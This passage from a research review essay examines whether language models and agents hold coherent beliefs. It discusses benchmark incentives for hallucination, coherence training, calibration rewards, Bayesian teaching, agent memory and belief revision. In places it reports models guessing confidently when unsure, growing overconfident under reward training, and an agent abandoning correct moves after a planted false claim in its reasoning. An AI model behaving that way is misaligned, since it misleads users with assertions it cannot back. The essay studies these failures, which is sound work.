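In general, if a model has a probability p of being right and a mistake costs L points, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, while abstaining earns 0. Answering is worthwhile only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). When mistakes cost nothing, this threshold is zero, and even a wild guess is better than abstaining. Someone who wants answers only above a confidence of t should therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is 3 points for a threshold of 0.75. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for this threshold, a slip that the later version in *Nature* corrects.)

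Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing factual errors. On these tests, every question is in effect a request for a guess. But chatbot users normally haven't asked for a guess, and they take the reply as an assertion.

The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two 2025 OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers first asked the questions in the usual way, then added that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

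| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, usual question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, usual question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the usual questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many mistakes. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead.

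The table also suggests that GPT-5-mini abstained mostly where it didn't know the answer. Telling it to guess made it answer another 62% of the questions but raised its overall accuracy by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed much the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right. When it chose to answer, though, it was right only about 43% of the time.

If a question states the penalty for a wrong answer, a model could in principle decide for itself when to answer. Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, offering partial credit for abstaining equivalent to a given penalty for mistakes. The models abstained more often as the stakes rose, but at stakes equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for a mistake, all four still had negative scores and would have done better by never answering.

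The models became more reliable when they answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. With the usual questions, which didn't include the scoring rule, this check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each mistake lost a point. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. When the question included the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

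These results show that common tests favour guessing, but not how much of models' guessing the tests cause. Developers may use test scores mainly to choose between versions of a model, which influences its behaviour less directly than a reward does. Experiments that change the reward are better evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which reinforcement learning gave some credit for answering "I don't know". Moderate credit considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

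A model might earn credit for abstaining by learning which kinds of questions are risky, such as those about obscure dates, without assessing whether it has the information to answer each one. Researchers could test for this by giving it a reliable document that answers a question it had declined. A model that tracks its own reasons should now answer, while one that avoids that type of question might still decline. Such credit also wouldn't have helped in the traffic-light conversation, because DeepSeek V4 Pro had already given the right answer.

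### Imitating authors who disagree

Pre-training rewards a model for imitating many writers, and writers disagree. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), which builds on Brandom's theory of meaning, proves that even a perfect imitator will give different credences in the same claim when the style of the question changes.

Suppose that two authors each wrote half of the training text. One always says that traffic lights detect metal and writes formally 70% of the time. The other always says that they weigh the cars and writes formally 30% of the time. If a passage is formal, the probability that the first author wrote it is

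(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

A perfect imitator will therefore give metal detection a credence of 0.7 when asked formally and 0.3 when asked casually. More text or a larger network won't remove the difference, because the model already predicts the text as well as possible.

A trader can profit from this with shares that pay $1 each if traffic lights detect metal. The trader sells the model one share for 70 cents in a formal conversation and buys one from it for 30 cents in a casual one. If the lights detect metal, the two payouts cancel, and if they don't, neither share pays, so the trader keeps 40 cents either way.

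This larger figure, 0.40, is the figure in Dragonevskiy's theorem. But the paper limits the trader to one share in total, counting both purchases and sales, so the trader can only buy half a share and sell half a share. The sure gain is then 0.20 per unit of total stake, the same measure of profit that Andrews and Sarkar use. Dragonevskiy also uses 0.20 in the training experiments.

One might object that the imitator hasn't made a mistake, because formal writing in its training text is evidence about the author, and a rational reader would use it. Dragonevskiy agrees, but answers that users can phrase a question however they like, and their phrasing is not evidence about traffic lights. This seems right for most questions, but technical vocabulary may suggest that the user is an engineer, and what an engineer takes for granted is some evidence.

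A stronger version of the objection is that the imitator's probabilities are about what writers will say, not about traffic lights. The probability that a writer will say "metal" differs from the probability that the lights detect metal. A system could consistently predict that formal writers usually say one thing and casual writers another, whatever it believes, if anything. So the theorem shows that nobody can treat a perfect imitator's token probabilities as its credences about what the writers were discussing, but it doesn't prove that the imitator has incoherent beliefs. This fits well with Hofweber and colleagues' view that base models have no beliefs. Users still have a problem, though, because they need an answer that doesn't depend on how formally they write.

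The theorem covers only models that imitate their training text perfectly, and later training changes what chatbots say. Dragonevskiy therefore tested four small chat models by asking them in both Russian and English whether the same claims were true. The average guaranteed profit from differences between the two languages was 0.064 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.151 for the smaller 1.5B version. Within a single language, the models were much more coherent by the study's main measure, and all four fell below the level at which Dragonevskiy had planned to abandon the project.

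### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to remove these opportunities for profit. Earlier work had also trained models to be more coherent. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, found that small models gradually became more coherent through further training on text they had generated themselves. Dragonevskiy's method instead uses a trader that looks for contradictions. Training tries to reduce the total

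task loss + λ · profit + μ · (p − t)²

The task loss penalises wrong answers about known facts, and the profit is the amount the trader is guaranteed to win. In the last term, p is the model's credence in a claim, and t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. The constants λ and μ weight the second and third terms.

The first experiment left out the last term, and in two of its four runs the models did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of reasoning. A model can avoid contradictions by giving every claim a credence of 0.5, or by being extremely confident in a consistent set of claims that has little to do with the truth, and Dragonevskiy found both kinds of failure.

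The second experiment included all three terms, with ten runs:

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Profit from a claim and its negation (median) | Profit from asking in two formats (mean) | Correct on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% |
| Trained on facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| Trained with all three terms | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |

Training on facts alone made the model much more accurate but slightly less coherent, so rewarding right answers doesn't automatically produce answers that fit together. The full method greatly improved coherence without reducing accuracy, and eight of the ten runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance.

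Removing only the trader helped with negations, where the median profit was 0.118, but not with the difference between formats, which averaged 0.137. This supports Dragonevskiy's view that training has to compare a model's answers across contexts. Rewarding the truth in every format would also be enough in principle, because a model that was always right would never contradict itself. But a model that is still uncertain can apparently learn from many true answers and still treat the two formats differently.

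The method was less dependable on Qwen2.5-7B. It removed the profit from negations and roughly halved the profit from using two formats, but in one of four runs the model's accuracy on facts fell to 51%. This collapse did not recur in four later runs with different values of λ or μ, which is encouraging, but four runs are too few to show that changing these values reliably prevents it.

The low profits also hide overconfidence. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B was already nearly certain about most of the claims, including many about invented things. A model that is certain of everything will pass many tests of coherence, so part of the apparent improvement with size was only greater confidence.

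Training against the trader doesn't correct factual errors by itself. As Dragonevskiy points out, a flat-Earther with consistent beliefs offers the trader no guaranteed profit. The improvement in accuracy came mostly from training on facts, since the model that received only this training did almost as well.

Some evidence suggests that the model learned more than the exact wording of its exercises. Dragonevskiy repeated the training on another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, and then tested it with a new Russian expression for "it is false that". The guaranteed profit from negations was higher than with the familiar wording, but only about a twenty-fourth of the profit for a model trained only on facts. This is a good test of whether coherence transfers, but not of whether credences follow the truth. To test that, researchers could give the model new evidence about a mountain's height in English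 and then ask about the mountain in Russian. A model with one credence in the claim should change it in both languages, and in the direction the evidence supports.

### Rewards for honest confidence

A model can also learn to state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, give an answer, and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. Software checks the answer and sets y to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward combines correctness with a penalty based on the Brier score:

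R = y − (q − y)²

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can expect the best score by reporting its real probability. To see why this one is, suppose that the answer has a probability p of being right. The model then earns 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² with probability 1 − p. The average is

E[R] = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, stating 50% earns 0.45, and stating 100% earns 0.40. The other term, p², rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right.

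Squaring the error is essential. If the penalty were the distance between q and y, a model with a 70% chance of being right would have an average penalty of 0.42 if it stated 70% but only 0.30 if it stated 100%, so it would do better by exaggerating its confidence. The reward for correctness matters too, because without it a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that was sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

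Damani and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, makes calibration worse. Their method substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, both on the kinds of question used in training and on others. This is fairly direct evidence that the reward causes some of the overconfidence, and the improvement on other kinds of question makes it less likely that the models just memorised suitable percentages.

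But a model can be well calibrated without judging individual claims well. If it answers 60% of history questions correctly, it can say "60%" every time and be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score rewards it for separating answers that are likely to be right from the others, but it could do this by noticing that some questions look difficult. Researchers could change the evidence for one claim while keeping the question the same, and see whether the stated confidence changes accordingly.

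Researchers could also test whether a model's stated confidence guides its decisions. Suppose the model states 60% confidence in an answer and is then told that a correct answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and declining scores 0. It should decline, because answering has a positive expected score only above 75% confidence. If it answers anyway, the stated 60% may still be a good prediction of its accuracy, but it isn't guiding the model's behavior the way a credence would.

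### Learning from an ideal reasoner

Correct answers can be poor examples for a learner if nobody could have worked them out from the evidence available. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore trained models to imitate a program that makes the best possible guess. The program recommends flights to a simulated user with hidden preferences over five rounds. In each round, it chooses from three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and learns which one the user prefers only after making its recommendation.

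The program starts by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities after each choice the user makes. If the user picks an expensive direct flight over a cheap one with two stops, for example, the program gives more weight to preferences that would explain this choice. After five rounds, its recommendations are right 81% of the time. Most of the models Qiu and colleagues tested barely improved after the first round.

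The researchers fine-tuned three small models on the program's recommendations, including its mistakes. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on the recommendations of an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user would choose. The table gives the final accuracy of Gemma 2 9B. Neither kind of training included hotels or shopping.

| | Flights | Hotels | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
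| Before training | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Taught by the oracle | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Taught by the Bayesian program | 76% | 66% | 73% |

Training on the program's recommendations worked better than training on the oracle's, although the program was often wrong. In the first round, the oracle recommends the right flight even though nothing in the conversation supports that choice. A model that imitates the oracle may learn to commit to a flight without evidence, much as scoring models on accuracy encourages them to guess. The program's recommendations are based only on information the model also has.

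The transfer to shopping is the most impressive result, because real products have too many features for anyone to write down all the possible preferences. The taught models also improved over successive rounds when the choices came from 500 real people. The original models did well with these people from the start, apparently because they predicted by default that most people like cheap flights, but they didn't improve with more choices. So a model can predict accurately without learning anything about the particular user.

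In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined Qiu and colleagues' versions of Gemma to find out whether the taught model holds beliefs about the user or only behaves as if it did. The version taught by the program agreed with the program's recommendations 84% of the time, and the version taught by the oracle agreed with them 69% of the time. When the program-taught version disagreed, it tended to favour the program's second choice, as one would expect from a reasoner with slightly inaccurate credences.

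Probes could read estimates of the user's preferences from the activations of both versions, more accurately in the version taught by the program. The researchers then edited the activations to represent a different preference, such as one for short flights. If a model uses its estimate, its recommendation should change when the program's would and otherwise stay the same. On a measure where guessing scores 0.50, the version taught by the program scored 0.77 and the one taught by the oracle scored 0.52. Random edits of the same size had almost no effect. The version taught by the oracle therefore seems to have information about the user that it hardly uses.

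Giving the oracle's pupil the other model's representations raised its score only to 0.61, so better estimates weren't enough. The researchers also calculated the best recommendation exactly from the estimates that the probes had read. This raised agreement with the program by 9 percentage points for the oracle's pupil but by only 2 for the other model, which was already making nearly full use of its estimates.

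The model taught by the program was rewarded only for its recommendations, but training also gave it an internal estimate that changes with the user's choices and influences what it recommends. This is a much better reason to attribute beliefs to the model than its accuracy alone. Tsvilodub and colleagues reasonably conclude that it is still not a genuine Bayesian decision maker, because its estimates are imperfect and it uses them only partly.

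A belief should also change when the reasons for it fail. If the user explains that a colleague made the last choice by mistake, the model should return to its previous estimate, but it shouldn't change its estimate if the user merely complains that the recommendations are bad. A model that had learned only to follow the latest message would probably change its estimate in both cases.

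## Agents: memory, acting on beliefs, and changes in architecture

In the flight task, Gemma's estimate of the user's preferences disappears when the conversation ends. An agent that books travel for the same person every month has to keep that estimate between sessions and spend money based on it. People's beliefs likewise last while nobody is asking about them, and guide what people do as well as what they say. So agents can fall short of commitment in ways that a chatbot can't. An agent can describe a situation correctly and then act as if the description were false, or keep acting on a claim long after the reason for it has gone.

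### Acting against available information

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an agent's moves fit what it seems to know. The researchers put gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of GPT-OSS-120B, in a 9×9 text maze where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the model received the whole map, wrote some reasoning, and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they had the model choose each move without reasoning.

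To estimate the model's beliefs, they trained probes to read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together, the probes give a probability q(s) for each possible state s of the maze. The researchers inferred the model's values from its behaviour, by searching for a value g for each state that would best explain the moves it made. If T(s, a) is the state that move a leads to from s, the belief-action gap is

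R = max over a′ of [ Σ q(s)·g(T(s, a′)) ] − Σ q(s)·g(T(s, a))

The first term is the expected value of the best move, given the model's beliefs, and the second is the expected value of the move it made. Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.8 to one cell and 0.2 to another. Moving right leads to a state worth 2 from the first cell and 0 from the second, so its expected value is 1.6. Moving up is worth 1 from either cell. If the model moves up, the gap is 0.6.

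The average gap fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 with it, but the probes became less accurate after reasoning. On states left out of their training, they identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, and their accuracy about the key fell from 100% to 89.5%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's actions fit its beliefs better without making those beliefs more precise.

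The conclusion depends on some weak measurements. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing. When the values predict moves poorly, many moves will look like mistakes, so part of the larger gap before reasoning probably comes from the poorer fit. The researchers also fitted the two sets of values separately, so 0.467 and 0.268 may not be on the same scale. The probes read only the last three tokens before the move, which may encode the chosen direction more than the position.

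In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked, that the wall was there. These look like the clearest kind of failure to act on a belief, but three cases are very few, and each report came from a separate run of the network, so the question may have prompted the model to work out something it hadn't used when it moved.

In another experiment, which didn't rely on inferred values, Okcu and colleagues added one sentence to the model's reasoning, saying that its second choice of move was correct. If the model had so far given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the second choice. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched 62.5% of the time, whereas a neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6% of cases. A model has some reason to trust a conclusion in its own reasoning, but the map was still in view, so it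 could have checked the claim. The result resembles capitulation to an insistent user, except that the model gave in to a statement in its own reasoning.

### Ordinary memory and stale notes

The maze agent needed no memory because it saw everything at each step, but most agents do need one. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the program searches the agent's saved notes for relevant ones, adds them to the context, and updates the notes after the agent has acted. The search typically favours notes that resemble the current request. An old note and its replacement resemble the request about equally, so the search may return either. *StaleBench* (2026) reports that, in tests with real facts, such a search returned the outdated version 53% of the time.

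It's harder still when the new information never mentions the old. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a leg broken at basketball. The second message doesn't contradict the first, but an assistant that then plans a week of cycling has failed to infer that the user can't cycle for now. The researchers wrote 400 such pairs with the help of language models and hid them in up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation. For each pair, they asked whether the old fact still held, asked a question that assumed it did, and made a request that depended on the new fact, such as a plan for this week's commute.

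| | Asked directly | Question assumes the old fact | Request for help | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| CUPMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

The last row is the researchers' own memory system. The other models had the whole history in their context, except for some filler that the researchers cut for GPT-4o-mini, so the evidence was still available to them when they failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised that a fact was out of date when asked, but seldom objected when a question presupposed that fact.

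The low scores are partly excusable, because a request for help with somebody's daily ride is some evidence that the person still rides. Some of the pairs are also debatable. In one, a bark scorpion in a user's boot, driven indoors by dry heat, is supposed to overturn the belief that the user lives in Portland, but a careful assistant might ask instead. These doubts don't explain scores near zero, but they make 100% a questionable target.

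Separate memory systems mostly didn't help. The best existing one, LightMem, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions but still got 56.1% of those wrong. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of misreading in isolation. They gave two small Qwen models four numbered notes and told them that a later note replaces an earlier one on the same subject. With the current note and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When an outdated note took the place of an unrelated one, Qwen3-14B answered 87.8% correctly and Qwen2.5-7B 44.6%.

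In one of these cases, the old note attributed *The Marriage of Figaro* to Pierre Beaumarchais and the new one attributed it to Thomas Kyd. Beaumarchais did write the play, and many of the other old notes were also true. The models may therefore have been relying on what they learned in training, which is a different fault from overlooking which note is newer. Under either explanation, a correct note in the context doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

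A wrong note can also keep an agent from discovering the error. Liao and colleagues imagine an agent that gets no reply from a web service several times and writes that the service has failed. From then on it avoids the service, so it never gets the reply that would correct the note.

### A store of claims

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) described an early alternative to loose notes. The system queried a question-answering model about animals and plants, and saved each answer as a sentence, a verdict and a weight, such as ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9). The researchers also supplied 2,612 weighted rules, for example that nothing is both a bird and a fish. A separate program, a MaxSAT solver, then searched for the set of verdicts that violated the smallest total weight of answers and rules.

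The model answered that a pine is a plant and also that it is a vertebrate, which the rules forbid. Dropping "plant" would have conflicted with many other answers, including that a pine is a tree, so the solver dropped "vertebrate". The system also showed the model relevant earlier answers. The model first answered that a swallow has gills, but answered that it doesn't after being shown that a swallow is not a fish. Together, the two methods raised the system's accuracy score from 69% to 87%. The solver alone raised the share of applicable rules that the answers obeyed from 72.5% to 96%.

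The solver sometimes made answers consistent by replacing a true one with a false one. It rejected the correct answer that a rat is not a cat because several weak rules about tails and catching mice together outweighed the strong rule supporting that answer. The method also needs someone to write the rules, which is feasible for animals but not for every topic a user might raise.

Later designs record more about each claim. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a claim's source, its version and the reason behind it. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, built a store that labels each claim as the model's own knowledge, a retrieved document, an inference or something a user said. The program assigns the label according to how it obtained the claim, so nobody has to trust the model's account of its sources.

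Cochinescu's store also has a fixed rule for revision. If a user disputes a stored claim, the program accepts the correction only if its confidence in the claim is below 0.75 or a retrieved document supports the correction. Any user can therefore overwrite a weakly held claim, even when a document contradicts the user. Exact revision by the AGM rules can take far too long, as Almeida and Casals note, so a working system needs something simpler. In tests with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, the program accepted 44% of true corrections to stored claims and 15% of false ones, so it can distinguish the two, but not well. The system also missed several targets that Cochinescu had set in advance.

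Liao and colleagues' system keeps several explanations with a probability for each, so that "the service is down" doesn't erase "the service is busy". Each new observation with strength Δ raises the probability p of an explanation it supports to

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

With p = 0.6 and Δ = 0.5, one observation raises the probability to 0.8 and a second to 0.9. The system had the best average results on two benchmarks, one of long conversations and one of simulated household tasks. But the formula treats every observation as independent, even though three failed calls in one minute probably have the same cause.

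Estimating how reliable each observation is seems to matter more than the formula used to update beliefs. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that on part of the same conversation benchmark, Bayesian updating did no better than keeping the latest information, because the benchmark contains few contradictions and there was little to update. On a test with contradictions and outdated facts, updating helped considerably once the system had an estimate of each observation's reliability. Representing uncertainty explicitly can also help agents act. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), agents made better decisions when the system tracked where unseen objects might be as well as what the agents had already seen.

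### When a source is withdrawn

Changing one claim is easier than updating the other claims that may depend on it. CUPMem, the system in the last row of the table, searches for affected notes as soon as new information arrives. For each one, a language model decides whether to keep it, mark it as outdated, replace it or record that the present state is unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, well above that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far more capable model. But Gemini still did much better on requests for help, so marking a note as outdated doesn't ensure that the agent will plan accordingly.

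In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that records which claims depend on which. Suppose an agent believes that its user is free on Friday afternoon, concludes that a 3 p.m. meeting is possible, and prepares to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. The flight contradicts only the claim that the user is free, but the conclusion and the plan to schedule the meeting have also lost their support. The system finds such links by asking a language model whether the later claim would still hold if the earlier one failed and everything else stayed the same. It withdraws the later claim only if the answer is no and no independent support remains.

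On one-step chains, this system scored 82.7% for finding the right claims to withdraw, compared with 75.8% for the researchers' version of CUPMem. On chains of three or more steps, the scores were 75.1% and 49.1%. The researchers wrote all 50 test cases themselves, and only ten had long chains. The system's first search found 62.5% of the true dependencies. The same model proposes the links and checks them, so it can repeat a mistake when checking.

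Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, records support in a form that makes withdrawal a matter of simple set arithmetic. Whenever the agent writes a claim, it also lists bundles of evidence, each of which it takes to be sufficient alone. In Choudhary's example, a student reports that wolves live in Duisburg and cites two books, A and B, either of which would do. Suppose the student is an agent that also has a leaflet on dogs, D, and a farming guide, F, and goes on to draw further conclusions:

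| Claim | Bundles of evidence | If book A is withdrawn | If book B is withdrawn too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves live in Duisburg | {A}, {B} | Stays | Goes |
| The wolves have cubs | {A} | Goes | Goes |
| Walkers should keep dogs on leads near the den | {A, D} | Goes | Goes |
| Farmers should fence their sheep | {A, F}, {B, F} | Stays | Goes |

The agent keeps a claim if at least one of its bundles contains nothing that has been withdrawn. It drops the advice to walkers, even though the leaflet on dogs is still sound, because that advice also depended on the claim that the wolves have cubs. It keeps the advice to farmers because it can still derive that advice using book B. Dropping a claim does not show that it is false. The wolves may well have cubs, but the agent no longer has a reason to say so.

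Choudhary tested the method on an agent's notes from 300 cancer research abstracts, including 61 from retracted papers. Ordinary clean-up, which deletes only the claims taken directly from a retracted paper, reduced the share of searches that returned unsupported material from 32.2% to 28.0%. Using the bundles reduced it to 0.8%. Rebuilding the notes without the retracted papers would not have shown what to delete, because two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed from each other almost five times as much as a build with the retracted papers differed from one without them.

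The bundles are still the model's own account of its reasons, which may be wrong. Choudhary checked them by removing the withdrawn evidence and asking the model five times whether it would still reach the conclusion. This is close to Bondy's test of what a belief is based on. Over ten further trials with randomly chosen papers, the bundles wrongly kept 18% of the judgments that two names meant the same thing and 41% of the summaries. A summary contains several claims, and evidence for one sentence had been enough to keep the whole summary. When the model listed evidence for each sentence, the bundles agreed with the check between 88% and 100% of the time, though the model also wrote much shorter sentences. The check doesn't establish that the remaining sources support a conclusion, because the model may still reach it from what it learned in training.

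### Otto's notebook

If a store like this is coherent and the network only reads it, it is unclear whether anything in the system believes the claims in it. Andy Clark and David Chalmers considered a similar case in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

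Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person could look up as a belief. They count what is in Otto's notebook because he consults it whenever it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and trusts what he finds without further thought. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they are less sure that this is necessary.

An agent's program can consult its store at every step, but the search may return the wrong entry, and the network may not follow the right one. If Otto often read "53rd Street" and then walked to 42nd, we wouldn't say that his notebook held his beliefs. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, the entries in a store are candidates for belief only to the extent that the agent retrieves and follows them. Researchers can measure this by changing an entry and checking whether the agent acts differently on tasks that don't mention the entry.

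Following every entry in its store isn't ideal for a network either, because it would then believe whatever anyone managed to write there. Otto, by contrast, would be suspicious of a notebook entry that put the museum on the Moon.

A deeper difficulty is that Otto already has a mind for the notebook to extend, while an agent's network may not have one. If nothing in the network is a belief, the comparison with Otto gives no reason to think that adding a notebook would create one. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object even to Otto's case, arguing that being connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it.

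A defender can answer that the belief needn't be in the network. Kassner and colleagues ascribe beliefs to the overall system, and in some designs it's hard to place them anywhere else. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) keeps an agent's credences outside the language model and changes them only by Bayes' rule. The model interprets what the agent hears and puts the current credence into words, but the credence is stored in a separate component that can't interpret language. Like the systems reply to Searle's Chinese room, this shows only that the whole system might believe something.

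An interpretationist should be fairly content with such a store, provided that the agent's behaviour follows it. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, the store might even have a better claim than the network, if its designers built it to hold truths and to drop an entry when evidence shows it is false. However, the update depends on the network interpreting its input correctly. If the network mistakes a sarcastic remark for agreement, updating by Bayes' rule will carry that error into the store.

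The store matters most if the product as a whole holds the commitments, because an assistant that had contradicted itself could check which answer had the better source and retract the other. But *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs may be spread over its memory, context, summaries and weights. If the store and the weights conflict, the product has no settled view unless one reliably overrides the other.

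### Learning in the weights

The rival approach is continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing after deployment. The agent wouldn't need to find a note and read it correctly, because what it had learned would be part of the network itself. Slocum and colleagues also found that facts they implanted by training were firmer than those they put in a prompt. And an agent whose weights keep changing could meet Helton's requirement that a believer be able to give up a belief.

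However, if an agent learned in this way that its user had moved to Lisbon, everyone else's model would change too, unless the company kept separate weights for each user. Training on new material can also degrade what a network learned earlier, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Kassner and colleagues left their model's weights unchanged partly for this reason. Training on even a single false fact made Sutradhar and Roger's models worse at telling real things from invented ones.

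Withdrawing a reason is harder still. Once a network has learned about the wolves from books A and B, no record shows how each book changed its weights, so nobody can simply subtract book A. Engineers could retrain the model without that book, which takes a lot of computation, or train the model to deny what the book claimed. But the agent should only stop asserting that the wolves have cubs, and training it to assert that they have none would replace one unsupported claim with another. Slocum and colleagues' models also absorbed most false claims from documents that carried a notice saying the claims were false, whereas a store can at least reject an entry because of its source.

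The two approaches could work together. An agent could keep new claims in a store with their sources, and its developers could train the network only on the claims that passed checks. They would still need a way to undo the training if a source later proved unreliable. To test such a method, they could teach the system about Duisburg from both books and then withdraw book A. The system should then still say that wolves live there and that farmers need fences, but stop warning walkers about a den.
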